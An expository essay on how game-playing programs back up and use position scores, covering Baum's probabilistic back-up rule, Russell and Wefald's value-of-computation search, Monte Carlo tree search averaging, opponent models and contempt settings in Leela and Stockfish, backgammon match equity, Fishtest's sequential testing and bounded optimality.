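Nau's explanation of the two rules depends on how much the program will learn before it has to choose again. Eric Baum built this into the calculation in *On Optimal Game Tree Propagation for Imperfect Players* (1992). He proposed a model of how deeper search brings new information about the chance of winning, and derived the back-up rule from it.

Suppose White will have to choose between positions X and Y. The program now gives White a 0.6 chance of winning from X and 0.5 from Y. By the time White chooses, a closer look will have changed the estimate for X to 0.8 or 0.4, and the estimate for Y to 0.7 or 0.3, with equal and independent chances. White will then take the higher one. It will be 0.8 half the time, 0.7 a quarter of the time and 0.4 a quarter of the time, so the choice is worth

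0.5 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.675.

If White learned nothing before choosing, its probability of winning would be 0.6, as in minimax. If White learned for certain which positions were won, the probability would be 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, as in the product rule.

To use this method in a deeper tree, the program has to pass up the whole distribution of possible values, not just its mean. If two values are independent, the chance that the higher one is at most *x* is the product of the chances that each is at most *x*. In the example, X is at most 0.7 half the time and Y always is, so the higher value is at most 0.7 half the time. On Black's turn, the program multiplies the chances that each value is above *x* to get the chance that the lower one is above *x*.

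Baum and Smith (1997), in *A Bayesian-Approach to Relevance in Game Playing*, turned this into a full search method. According to Frank, the program models how it will evaluate a position later, and obtains the distribution for each leaf from statistics gathered in advance. For instance, if the values of positions with an unprotected queen often change on closer analysis, the program should give such a leaf a wide distribution.

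Baum reported that programs using the new back-up rule played kalah better than programs using either minimax or the product rule. He also extended the rule to games with draws and to leaves with correlated values. The basic version treats leaves as independent, as the product rule does, so it has the same weakness in chess.

### Choosing what to analyse

A program that knows which of its estimates are likely to change can also use this to decide where to search. I. J. Good had suggested something similar for chess in 1968. He defined a position's "agitation" as how much its estimated utility is expected to change, up or down, with further analysis. Both directions have to count, because a player who expects analysis to raise the estimate on average should raise it at once. A position in the middle of an exchange has high agitation, so a program should analyse it further, but it can stop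 at a quiet position. Quiescence search does roughly this by looking only at captures.

High agitation does not always make analysis worthwhile. Suppose a player has three moves:

| Move | Utility now | Utility after analysis | Agitation | Value of the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.80 (25%) or 0.40 (75%) | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.55 (50%) or 0.05 (50%) | 0.25 | 0 |

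C has the highest agitation, but analysing it would not change the player's choice of A. Analysing B is useful because there is a 25 per cent chance that the player will switch to B and gain 0.2.

Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, gave a formula for this gain. If α is the utility of the move that currently looks best and *p*(*x*) is the probability density of another move's utility after the analysis, the expected gain is

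∫<sub>α</sub><sup>∞</sup> *p*(*x*)(*x* − α) d*x*.

For B the integral becomes a single term, 0.25 × (0.80 − 0.60) = 0.05. Analysing the best move also has value, because it may turn out to be worse than the second-best.

Their program, MGSS\*, repeatedly analyses the position where the gain most exceeds the time penalty. When no gain exceeds the penalty, it plays the move that looks best. In the table, it would analyse B if the penalty were 0.01 and play A at once if it were 0.06. Alpha-beta search skips positions that can't affect the choice, and MGSS\* can also skip those that probably won't.

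To keep the calculation manageable, the program values each analysis as if it were the last before the move. Suppose A is worth 0.6 and Black has two replies to B, each worth 0.5 to White. Analysing a reply will change its value to 0.8 or 0.2 with equal probability, independently of the other reply. Changing one reply can't raise the lower of the two values above 0.5, so the program assigns no value to analysing either. But analysing both would gain 0.05 on average, because there is a 25 per cent chance that both will rise to 0.8, making B worth 0.2 more than A.

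Russell and Wefald knew that this single-step assumption does not hold in general. Hay, Russell and colleagues later proved in *Selecting Computations* (2012) that whenever a policy based on the assumption continues the analysis, the best possible policy would also continue, so the assumption can make a program stop too early but never too late.

MGSS\* beat alpha-beta search at Othello with the same evaluation function while examining significantly fewer positions. *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, 2013), a paper from about 1990, gives figures for a later version, MGSS2, which examines one reply at a time and allows for replies it has not yet seen. If scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the lowest reply so far scores −1.0 with four still to come, the expected lowest score is about −1.29. MGSS2 uses this figure where minimax would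 use −1.0.

| Opponent | MGSS2 wins | Alpha-beta wins | Positions examined by MGSS2 | Positions examined by alpha-beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-beta, 2 plies | 8 | 8 | 9,280 | 44,866 |
| Alpha-beta, 6 plies | 6 | 2 | 76,371 | 4,640,323 |

Against the six-ply search, MGSS2 examined about a sixtieth as many positions. Eight games are too few to show that it was stronger, since a player with even chances would win at least six of them about 14 per cent of the time. The counts also leave out the time spent choosing what to examine, so MGSS2 saves time only if it spends less than about 60 times as long on each position as the six-ply search does.

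Frank makes the same point about MGSS\*, whose running time grew faster than the size of its tree. He thought Baum and Smith had overcome this and several other problems. Their program values a leaf as part of a longer series of analyses, so it can assign value to examining both replies in the example above. They claimed that, under reasonable assumptions, its running time was proportional to the size of the tree, and so within a small constant factor of alpha-beta search. But even a small factor matters in chess if the other engine is also pruning most of its tree.

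### What Monte Carlo tree search averages

AlphaZero, a program by the company DeepMind that taught itself chess, and Leela Chess Zero, which follows its design, use a simpler rule to decide where to search. On each pass through the tree, the program follows the move *a* with the highest value of

*Q*(*a*) + *c P*(*a*) √*N* / (1 + *n*(*a*)).

*Q*(*a*) is the average result of earlier passes through move *a*, on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. *P*(*a*) is the probability the neural network assigned to the move before any search. *N* is the number of earlier passes through all the moves in the position, *n*(*a*) is the number through this move, and *c* determines how much the program explores. With *c* = 1.5 and 100 earlier passes, three moves might compare as follows.

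| Move | *P* | Passes | *Q* | Exploration term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 62 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| B | 0.3 | 30 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.2 | 8 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.38 |

The next pass goes through C, even though it has the lowest average, because the program has hardly tried it. When the search ends, the program normally plays the move with the most passes, which here is A.

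Each value in the average resembles an expected utility. The network learns from games the program plays against itself, and estimates the chance of a win minus the chance of a loss, which is Good's formula with *λ* = 1. But the average of these values is not the move's expected utility. Suppose Black has a strong reply worth −0.2 to White and a weak one worth +0.6.

| Passes through the strong reply | Passes through the weak reply | Average for White |
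|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | +0.20 |
| 90 | 10 | −0.12 |
| 99 | 1 | −0.19 |

The program spent 10 per cent of its search on the weak reply, so the average of −0.12 would be White's expected utility if Black also played that reply 10 per cent of the time. A longer search would usually lower the program's percentage without any change in the opponent. As the passes concentrate on the strong reply, the average approaches the minimax value of −0.2. Until then, it lies between the minimax value and a plain average of the replies.

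Averaging protects the program from isolated errors. If one score out of 100 is too high by 1, the average rises by only 0.01, while minimax search might choose the move because of that score. But averaging also makes the program slow to react to a real discovery. Suppose a move has averaged +0.3 over 900 passes when the program finds that Black can force checkmate. The average falls to 0 only after another 270 passes through the mating line, unless the program treats proven results separately.

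The selection formula comes from work on bandit problems, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines and keeps the winnings from every pull. It also does not estimate the value of further analysis. Hay and colleagues objected to using UCT, an earlier rule of this kind, in game search. Trying a move in an imaginary game takes only time, so a program has less reason than the gambler to avoid one that looks bad. The program also has to stop searching at some point and play.

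Hay and colleagues also showed that the value of analysing a move can depend on the alternatives. Suppose A is worth −1.5 or +1.5 and B is worth 0.25 or 1.75, each with equal chances, and a third move has a known value. If the third move is worth −2, analysing B is useless as a next step, because B will look better than the other moves whatever the result. Analysing A might reveal something better than B. If the third move is worth 1, analysing B is more useful than analysing A, because the player can switch to the third move if B turns out badly. A bandit rule that scores each move only on its own results would rank A and B the same way in both cases. In simple choice problems and in Go, Hay and colleagues found that rules based on the value of computation did better than the bandit rules.

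### Why fast minimax is still competitive in chess

Minimax engines still win most top chess tournaments, although Leela has finished ahead of Stockfish in some. Stockfish and Reckless, the two finalists in the Top Chess Engine Championship of early 2026, both use alpha-beta search with small neural networks.

Speed is probably the main reason game programs have usually searched with scores instead of probabilities. Plaat writes that minimax dominated game research from 1950 to 2006 and describes it as an efficient way to pass single numbers up a tree. A program that passes probabilities or whole distributions up the tree can't skip as much of it as alpha-beta search does, and it does more work at each position.

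Minimax also seems to lose less accuracy in chess than in Pearl's game, because Chi and Nau's *r* is probably lower in chess. Better evaluation functions further reduce the difference between minimax and the product rule when they give probabilities close to 0 or 1. If Black can choose between positions that White wins with probabilities 0.98 and 0.99, minimax gives 0.98 and the product rule gives about 0.97. With exact values of 0 and 1, the two rules always agree.

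Modern alpha-beta engines also search selectively. Besides futility pruning, they search less deeply after moves that come late in their ordering, and more deeply where one move stands out from the rest. These rules serve much the same purpose as Russell and Wefald's formula, but the engine can apply them with a few comparisons instead of an integral. Programmers can test each rule by having the engine play thousands of games.

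The tournament engines also differ in their networks, in how many positions they evaluate and usually in their hardware, so the results don't show that taking a minimum is better than averaging. A fair test of the back-up rule would keep the network and the computing time the same, and would have to separate the rule from the choice of which positions to search. Richard Korf and David Chickering's best-first minimax search of 1996, for example, grows its tree selectively, much as Monte Carlo tree search does, but passes scores up by minimax.

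## Fallible opponents, draws and the state of the match

Minimax search, the product rule and Monte Carlo tree search all choose the same move against a beginner as against a world champion, and the same move in the first game of a match as in a last game that the player has to win. A human player would often change moves to suit the opponent or the state of the match, and programmers have tried several ways to make engines do the same.

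### Setting traps in lost positions

Suppose White is in a lost position and has two moves. After move A, all three of Black's replies win. After move B, only one reply wins and the other two draw. Both moves have a true value of −1, so minimax search gives a program no reason to prefer B, although B is the better try.

According to Donkers's thesis on opponent models in game search, Peter Jansen proposed a simple remedy in 1992. Among the moves with the best true value, the program picks the one after which the smallest share of the opponent's replies keeps the result. The share is 3/3 after A and 1/3 after B, so the program plays B. This method never gives up any true value.

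Jansen worked on the ending with king and queen against king and rook. The side with the queen usually wins, but people find it hard to do. In 1977, grandmaster Walter Browne played it with the queen against the program Belle, which had a table of perfect moves. Browne started from two positions in which he could have won the rook within 31 moves. He drew the first game and won the second only on the 50th move.

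Jansen later had three programs play the rook's side against people. One chose at random among the moves that delayed defeat longest, and another used the rule above. The third used some knowledge of how people play and could choose a move that lost slightly sooner. It did better than the other two, so the longest defence was not the hardest for people to beat.

Reibman and Ballard (1983), in *Non-Minimax Search Strategies for Use Against Fallible Opponents*, built mistakes into the back-up rule. The program ranks the opponent's replies from best to worst and gives the reply with rank *r* a probability proportional to

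*s*(1 − *s*)<sup>*r*−1</sup>,

where *s* is the opponent's skill, between 0 and 1. On the opponent's turn, the program averages the values of the replies with these probabilities. On its own turn, it takes the maximum as usual. With *s* = 0.8 and three replies, the probabilities are about 0.81, 0.16 and 0.03. Move B is then worth −0.81 and move A is still worth −1. With *s* = 1 the opponent always finds the best reply, and the rule becomes minimax.

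Reibman and Ballard report that in certain situations their method helped at least as much as searching one ply deeper, even against perfect opponents. But the formula uses only a reply's rank, so it gives an opponent the same chance of missing an obvious recapture as of missing a quiet move that few players would find, provided each is the best reply. Donkers adds that the ranking depends on mistakes the opponent will make later, as if the opponent could foresee them but not avoid them. He knew of no program that had used the method in practical play.

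### Predicting the opponent's reply

In 1993, a group in Israel and another in the Netherlands independently designed a search for a player who knows the opponent's evaluation function. David Carmel and Shaul Markovitch made up the first group, and Hiroyuki Iida and colleagues the second. The method, opponent-model search, gives each position two values. *W* is the value that the opponent would calculate by minimax search, and *V* is the value to the player:

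- On the player's turn, *V*(*P*) is the largest *V* among the positions that follow.
- On the opponent's turn, *V*(*P*) is the *V* of the reply with the lowest *W*.

Donkers gives an example in which move A is worth 7 by either method. Move B allows two replies, with these scores. Both columns show scores from the player's point of view, so the opponent wants a low score.

| Reply to B | Player's score | Opponent's score |
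|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 6 |
| Second | 6 | 7 |

Minimax search values A at 7 and B at 6, so it chooses A. Opponent-model search predicts the opponent's first reply, values B at 8 and chooses B. If the prediction is wrong, the player gets 6 instead of 7. With these values, B is worth the risk only if the prediction is right more than half the time.

The player can also lose out when the prediction is right. Suppose the first reply leads to a position worth 5, which the player has wrongly scored as 8. The opponent, who has judged the position better, will choose that reply. In minimax search, too high a score on one of the opponent's replies usually does little harm, because the program assumes that the opponent will avoid it. In opponent-model search, the program expects the opponent to choose the reply, so the same error draws the player toward that line of play.

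Donkers showed how serious this could be in Lines of Action, a board game in which players try to connect their pieces. A program with a good evaluation function played 60 games at each search depth against a program with a poor one. It then repeated the matches using opponent-model search with an exact copy of the opponent's evaluation function.

| Plies searched | Result with minimax | Result with the correct model |
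|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28–32 | 29–31 |
| 3 | 42–18 | 24–36 |
| 4 | 39–21 | 14–46 |
| 5 | 42–18 | 14–46 |

Knowing exactly how the opponent scored positions turned three clear wins into losses. Donkers put this down mainly to large errors in the scores.

He then removed those errors by returning to the ending with king and queen against king and rook. A version of Crafty played the rook's side with a table of perfect values and Crafty's own evaluation function as its model of the opponent. From the first of Browne's two positions, it held out for an average of 42.2 moves at the best setting, compared with 37.4 without the model. From the second, it mostly did worse than without the model. The two positions are mirror images after one move by each side, so the difference in results is hard to attribute to the positions themselves. With only 20 games for each setting, the results don't show that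 the model helped.

Other tests gave better results, but the gains were small. Carmel and Markovitch found a statistically significant improvement in checkers, which shrank as both programs got more time. In Othello, Gao and colleagues found gains of at most 4 per cent against an opponent that searched less deeply, and Donkers points out that none of these gains was statistically significant. In these experiments the programs had the opponent's evaluation function, which a tournament program rarely has.

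*Incorporating Opponent Models into Adversary Search* (Carmel and Markovitch, 1996) extended the opponent model to include what the opponent believes about the player. Donkers instead allowed for uncertainty about the opponent by assigning probabilities to several possible opponents. This worked better than relying on a single model, and sometimes beat minimax by a small margin in bao, an East African board game. However, the probabilities that best predicted the opponent's moves did not lead to the best play. The method also takes much more computation, and a minimax program could use that extra time to search deeper.

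### What a draw is worth

A player may also want to take into account how much a draw is worth. Good's formula, *p<sub>W</sub>* − *λp<sub>L</sub>*, does this with one number, *λ*. Suppose a sharp move gives chances of 0.30 for a win, 0.40 for a draw and 0.30 for a loss, and a quiet move gives 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05. The sharp move scores higher when *λ* is less than 0.8.

| Player | What to maximise | Sharp move | Quiet move |
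|---|---|---|---|
| Must win (*λ* = 0) | *p<sub>W</sub>* | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Values a draw halfway (*λ* = 1) | *p<sub>W</sub>* − *p<sub>L</sub>* | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Needs only a draw | 1 − *p<sub>L</sub>* | 0.70 | 0.95 |

A player who must win should choose the sharp move, which triples the chance of winning, while one who needs only a draw should choose the quiet move, which cuts the chance of losing from 30 to 5 per cent. For the player who needs only a draw, a win is worth no more than a draw, so *λ* has no finite value and the last row uses the chance of not losing instead. The two moves are equally good when 0.30 − 0.30*λ* = 0.10 − 0.05*λ*, which gives *λ* = 0.8.

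*λ* can change from game to game in a match. Suppose two equal players have two games left. Each has a 25 per cent chance of winning the last game, and a coin toss decides the match if they finish level. A player who is one point ahead has these chances of winning the match after the next game:

- After a win, the chance is 1.
- After a draw, it is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875.
- After a loss, it is 0.5.

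So *λ* is (0.875 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.875), or 3, and the leader should choose the quiet move. For the player a point behind, the same calculation gives 1/3, and the sharp move is better. If the match is level, *λ* is 1.

An engine that uses alpha-beta search passes a single number up the tree, which can't show the chance of a draw separately. Pio (2020), in *Stockfish has included WDL stats in engine output*, suggested that such an engine could still value draws less against a weaker opponent or when it needs a win. It would calculate *p<sub>W</sub>* − *λp<sub>L</sub>* at each leaf and pass up the result.

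This fits minimax search well in the last game of a match, because whatever one player gains the other loses. It fits less well in a tournament that awards three points for a win and one for a draw. Both players then have a *λ* of ½ and would like to avoid a draw, but a minimax search that gives the program this *λ* assumes the opponent has the opposite preferences and wants to draw.

### Contempt settings

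The oldest adjustment of this kind in chess engines is the contempt factor, the score at which the engine will accept a draw. At a setting of zero, an engine that evaluates its position as slightly worse will repeat moves to draw. Against a weak opponent, the user can set the value of a draw to, say, −0.5 pawns, and the engine will then play on unless it evaluates its position as at least that much worse. Against a strong opponent, the user can set the value of a draw above zero.

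This changes what the engine does when a draw is available, but most leaves of a search aren't drawn yet. Leela's network estimates the chance of a draw at every leaf, so the program can adjust every leaf's evaluation. *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (Leela Chess Zero, 2023) describes two adjustments, which the user can combine.

The first setting changes the value of a draw. It ranges from 0, for ordinary scoring, to −1, which treats a draw as a loss for White. A value of −1 suits Armageddon games, in which a draw counts as a win for Black. In the two-move example, any value below about −0.11 makes the sharp move better for White.

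The second changes the WDL probabilities themselves to suit the players. The user enters a rating for the players and the difference between them. A lower rating makes draws less likely, since weaker players make more mistakes, and the difference raises the stronger side's chances. In *Setting up WDL Contempt for Leela in Nibbler*, Sadler compares this to telling Leela that the opponent is rated 400 points lower and asking for openings that maximise the winning chances.

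A simplified calculation shows why this leads to sharper play. Suppose an opponent's weakness multiplies the player's odds of winning by 1.3 after the sharp move and divides the odds of losing by 1.3. After the quiet move, which gives the opponent fewer chances to go wrong, the factor is only 1.1.

| Move and opponent | Win | Draw | Loss | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp, equal opponent | 0.300 | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.500 |
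| Quiet, equal opponent | 0.100 | 0.850 | 0.050 | 0.525 |
| Sharp, weaker opponent | 0.358 | 0.394 | 0.248 | 0.555 |
| Quiet, weaker opponent | 0.109 | 0.845 | 0.046 | 0.532 |

The better move changes even though a draw is always worth half a point. This kind of contempt is therefore a simple model of the opponent, whereas the draw setting represents the player's own utilities.

The model is rough. It changes the values of positions but not the probabilities that the network gives to moves before the search, so Leela's developers recommend searching at least 10,000 positions. The search also assumes that both sides will see tactical combinations that players of the given rating would miss. For opening preparation, the developers suggest applying only half the effect, as a compromise between realistic and objective evaluation. Higher settings gradually lead the program to take too many risks.

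Stockfish also used to have a contempt setting. Its developers removed the setting in 2021, after failing to make it work with the neural network, and added a small term called optimism. The engine calculates this term from its own recent scores for the position. When the engine is ahead, the term rewards keeping pieces on the board. Optimism adjusts the style of play but does not depend on who the opponent is.

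There is a good argument for leaving such settings out of engines that mainly play each other. If the opponent nearly always finds the best reply, the average over replies is close to the minimum, and a trap gains almost nothing. The value given to a draw also matters less if no available move offers much chance of winning. When Leela's developers first let the program value draws differently, in 2020, the change had little effect on the choice of openings. Leela also did poorly in Armageddon games, because White had too little chance of beating another strong engine from the starting position.

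### Odds games against people

The argument doesn't apply when the opponent is human. In odds games the stronger player starts without one or more pieces. An engine that starts without a rook would lose against perfect play, so it depends on the opponent making mistakes. Minimax search would choose the line that loses least, which often means exchanging pieces. These exchanges make the opponent's task easier.

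Leela has played such games on Lichess since about the end of 2023. Sadler, an English grandmaster, wrote that the contempt feature worked very well there because keeping up the tension matters much more than playing the best moves. The bot often has to make its position objectively worse, for example by sacrificing more pawns, to get winning chances. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that the best contempt settings for larger odds were much the same as for knight odds. The important things were playing the opening sensibly and avoiding forced exchanges.

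In 2025, Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players at fast chess, played three matches against the bots. He drew a match at queen odds in bullet, the fastest form of the game. At blitz he lost 14–2 at knight odds and 9.5–4.5 at rook odds. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster and engine developer who helps run the project, reported the blitz scores in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* and noted that Nakamura had expected the extra material to make more of a difference.

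By December 2025 the bots had played just over a million games, about 70 per cent of them at queen odds. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), Leela was by then beating grandmasters by significant margins in rapid games at rook odds. People had to be nearly as strong as an international master, the title below grandmaster, to break even in blitz at queen odds.

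Longer time limits help the human player. Grandmaster Joel Benjamin won a classical match against Leela at knight odds (*GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*). Leela scored evenly when it started without the g1 knight and did worse without the b1 knight.

None of these matches included a version of Leela with contempt switched off, so they don't measure what contempt adds. Leela is also much stronger than any human even without contempt. *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* credits contempt with getting the project started, but says that networks trained for particular odds later proved much stronger than contempt alone. Not every handicap has its own network. In a blitz challenge described in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela odds challenges on Lichess* (2026), Leela gave queen-for-knight odds using a network trained for rook odds. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for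 odds games* (2024) describes how the developers trained the knight-odds network on games between Leela with contempt and an engine that imitates strong human play. The network therefore learns from the opponent's typical mistakes, and its scores come closer to the chance of beating a person from the position.

Specialisation may do the network little harm in ordinary games against people. In *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (2025), Kaufman said he was pretty sure it would win every game of standard chess against any human, unless they played many thousands. This is an expert's guess about opponents who make mistakes. Against another top engine, the same risky play could hurt the network's results.

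### The match score in backgammon

Backgammon programs routinely take the state of the match into account. Players usually play to a fixed number of points. An ordinary win counts one point, and a gammon, in which the loser has removed no pieces from the board, counts two. The doubling cube multiplies these values. Because the goal is to win the match, the program uses a match equity table to convert each possible result of the game into a chance of winning the match.

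One entry is easy to calculate. Suppose the leader needs one more point and the trailer needs two, the players are equally strong, and a fifth of all wins are gammons. Under the usual rules, nobody may double in the first game after a player comes within a point of victory. The trailer wins this game half the time. A gammon then wins the match at once, while an ordinary win leaves both players needing one point, with even chances. The trailer's chance of winning the match is

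0.5 × (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.30.

The programmer can fill in the rest of the table by working backwards from the end of the match, much as a tablebase works backwards from checkmate.

This entry changes a doubling decision. Suppose both players need two points and one of them doubles. If the opponent refuses, the doubler gets one point and the opponent's chance of winning the match falls to 0.30. If the opponent accepts, the game is worth two points and decides the match. The opponent should therefore accept if the chance of winning the game is above 30 per cent. When each point has the same value, the threshold is 25 per cent, as in the earlier example, so a player with a 27 per cent chance should accept in that case but refuse here.

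The score can also change the best way to play the checkers. Suppose the player needs either one or two points, the opponent needs one or two as shown, no one may double, and the two plays lead to these results:

| | Safe play | Bold play |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary win | 55% | 30% |
| Gammon win | 0% | 20% |
| Ordinary loss | 45% | 50% |
| Chance of winning the match if the player needs 1 and the opponent 2 | 77.5% | 75.0% |
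| Chance of winning the match if the player needs 2 and the opponent 1 | 27.5% | 35.0% |

The leader has no use for a gammon and should play safe. The trailer should play boldly, because winning a gammon would win the match. Unlike setting a trap, adjusting to the match score makes sense even against a perfect opponent, because the score changes what each result is worth.

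## Why programs use these scores anyway

Programmers keep an evaluation function if the program wins more games with it. The program itself doesn't have to maximise expected utility, because the programmer does something close to that by comparing whole programs. Let *R*(*f*) be the expected score of a program that uses the evaluation function *f*, with the search method, time limit and opponents held fixed. The programmer replaces *f* with *f*′ if *R*(*f*′) is greater than *R*(*f*).

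*R* is an expected utility for someone who values a draw halfway between a win and a loss. The programmer can estimate it without assigning a probability to each reply or a utility to each unfinished position, because the opponents' replies occur in the test games at their actual frequencies and every game ends in a result. A position's score affects *R* only through the moves the program plays because of it.

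### How Stockfish's developers test a change

Stockfish's developers make this comparison with Fishtest, a system that distributes test games among volunteers' computers. The new version plays the current one until a statistical test accepts or rejects the change. Stockfish's *Statistical Methods and Algorithms in Fishtest* calls this a generalised sequential probability ratio test.

The developers start with two hypotheses, for instance that a change adds nothing and that it adds a certain number of Elo points. The first implies probabilities *w*<sub>0</sub>, *d*<sub>0</sub> and *l*<sub>0</sub> for a win, a draw and a loss, and the second implies *w*<sub>1</sub>, *d*<sub>1</sub> and *l*<sub>1</sub>. After *W* wins, *D* draws and *L* losses, they calculate the log-likelihood ratio:

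LLR = *W* ln(*w*<sub>1</sub>/*w*<sub>0</sub>) + *D* ln(*d*<sub>1</sub>/*d*<sub>0</sub>) + *L* ln(*l*<sub>1</sub>/*l*<sub>0</sub>).

The same formula appears in Debian's *SPRT.cpp*, a source file from the Go program Leela Zero. A positive ratio means that the second hypothesis fits the results better. If developers tolerate a 5 per cent risk of each kind of error, they accept the change when the ratio rises above ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, and reject it when the ratio falls below −2.94. Otherwise the match continues.

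Suppose that a useless change would win 20 per cent of games, draw 60 per cent and lose 20 per cent, while a useful one would win 21 per cent, draw 60 per cent and lose 19 per cent. That is a gain of about 7 Elo points. Each win then adds 0.0488 to the ratio, each loss subtracts 0.0513, and draws add nothing. A test might go like this:

| Games | Wins | Draws | Losses | LLR | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
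| 2,000 | 410 | 1,200 | 390 | 0.00 | Continue |
| 6,000 | 1,245 | 3,600 | 1,155 | 1.50 | Continue |
| 10,000 | 2,085 | 5,990 | 1,925 | 2.99 | Accept |

After 2,000 games the new version is ahead, but its lead is halfway between what the two hypotheses predict, so the results favour neither. If the change is worth 7 points, the test needs about 5,300 games on average, compared with about 10,800 for a fixed-length test with the same error rates. The number of games needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gain, so detecting a 2-point gain would take about 64,000. Gary Linscott, who created Fishtest, wrote in the forum thread *sprt and margin of error* that its settings were meant for small improvements, and that someone expecting a gain of 60 or 70 points would probably choose others.

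Fishtest needs fewer games because it scores them in pairs, in which the two versions play the same opening with colours reversed. If an opening is so good for White that White always wins, each version gets one point from the pair, and the pair provides no evidence about which version is stronger. A test that treated the two games as separate would count their results as random variation and would need more games to detect a difference between the versions. Fishtest also uses another statistical test to identify volunteers' machines whose results differ too much from the rest.

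A change that passes may still be useless. Suppose that one proposal in ten brings the gain and the others do nothing. The test accepts 9.5 per cent of all proposals correctly and 4.5 per cent by mistake, so about a third of the accepted changes have no effect. If each change had to pass a second, independent test, that share would fall to about 2 per cent.

Developers can also test whether a simplification weakens an engine. According to *Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, a guide for engine programmers, common hypotheses for strong engines are a loss of 5 Elo points and no loss. The guide adds that the result doesn't show how many points a change is worth. Measuring that requires playing a fixed number of games. Next Chess Move ran 20,000 games between each development version and Stockfish 15. If 60 per cent of the games are draws, the margin of error is about 3 Elo points, larger than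 many of the gains developers look for.

For numbers such as pruning margins, Fishtest has an automatic tuning method called simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation. Suppose a programmer wants to adjust two margins. One version of the program raises the first margin and lowers the second, and another version does the opposite. They play each other, and the tuning program moves both margins a little towards the values in the winning version. It then repeats this with new random directions. In symbols, parameter *θ<sub>i</sub>* changes to

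*θ<sub>i</sub>* + *a r* Δ*<sub>i</sub>*/*c*,

where Δ*<sub>i</sub>* is +1 or −1 at random, *c* is the size of the trial change, *r* is the first version's average result minus the second's, and *a* sets the size of the step. A single step may move some parameters the wrong way, but such errors tend to cancel over many steps. The advantage is that one match gives some information about every parameter at once.

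### When a less accurate score wins more games

These tests measure the whole program, so a less accurate evaluation function can pass if the program calculates it faster. Kaindl's *Minimaxing* (1988) reports an experiment by Ken Thompson, co-creator of the chess program Belle. Thompson made versions of Belle that differed only in search depth and had them play 20 games against each other. Their ratings rose from 1091 at three plies to 2320 at eight, or about 250 points per ply.

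With 30 legal moves and good move ordering, each extra ply takes about 5.5 times as long in alpha-beta search. Doubling the speed therefore adds about 0.4 of a ply, or roughly 100 rating points on Thompson's figures. A cruder evaluation function that lost 60 points at equal depth but doubled the speed would make Belle about 40 points stronger. An extra ply probably helps a modern engine much less, because it already searches far deeper, so the trade-off between speed and accuracy has to be measured with new tests.

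The best evaluation function also depends on what the search does. If quiescence search already resolves captures, checking for undefended pieces in the evaluation function may waste time. Removing that check would make the scores less accurate without search but could make the program stronger. So a comparison of scores without search, such as the one in which Stockfish misjudged positions with simple captures, can't show which evaluation function is better for play.

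### The best program for a given machine

I. J. Good distinguished ordinary rationality from "Type II rationality", which he defined in 1971 as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". A chess player with Type II rationality stops analysing when more analysis isn't worth the time and effort.

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), found this standard hard to meet when applied to one decision at a time. They describe a chess program with a time limit for each move. To be rational in Good's sense, it must examine the positions that lead to the best choice within the limit. But working out which positions those are may take longer than choosing a move. A simple rule for selecting positions will often be suboptimal in a particular case, and that case alone can't justify using the rule.

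They proposed to judge programs instead of decisions. Let *M* be a machine, *L<sub>M</sub>* the set of programs that can run on it, and *E* the environments in which it will have to act. Let *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*) be the average utility that program *l* achieves on that machine in those environments. A program is bounded-optimal if it attains

max<sub>*l* ∈ *L<sub>M</sub>*</sub> *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*).

Deciding what to calculate is part of what a program does, so *V* already accounts for the time it takes. The best program may use a rule that wastes a tenth of its calculations in most positions, if every more careful rule takes more time to apply than it saves. Good's standard and this one coincide only if the designer is building the program for a single decision in a single situation.

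Russell and Subramanian contrast bounded optimality with calculative rationality, the ability to find the right answer eventually. A chess program that searched to the end of every game would be calculatively rational, but might take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long. Bounded optimality judges programs rather than individual actions, much as some ethical theories judge general rules, rather than single acts, by their consequences. Russell and Subramanian accept that the best program may be ugly. They cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who used a philosophy department's procedure for admitting doctoral students as an example of how the best procedure may be neither elegant nor illuminating.

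"Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents" constructs bounded-optimal programs for a simple class of machines, using an automated mail sorter as an example. For harder problems, it defines a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. Roughly, a program meets this standard if, when run on a machine that is faster by some constant factor, it does at least as well as the best program on the original machine once the problems are hard enough.

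Nobody can prove anything like this about a chess engine. Fishtest searches for a program with a higher *V*, but it goes in small steps from the current version. Suppose that one change loses 3 Elo points, another loses 2, and the two together gain 10. Developers who test them separately will reject both. Replacing Stockfish's hand-written evaluation with a neural network was a much larger step, and no series of small improvements to the old formula would have led to it. Stockfish is probably far from the best program that could run on the same hardware, but the tests give good evidence that each year's version is better than the last.

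### Simon's good-enough move

The economist Herbert Simon doubted that people maximise anything when they make complicated choices. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he suggested that they set an aspiration level, a standard that an option has to meet, then examine options one by one and take the first that meets it. He later called this satisficing. It requires only a coarse payoff, such as 1 for a satisfactory outcome and 0 for an unsatisfactory one.

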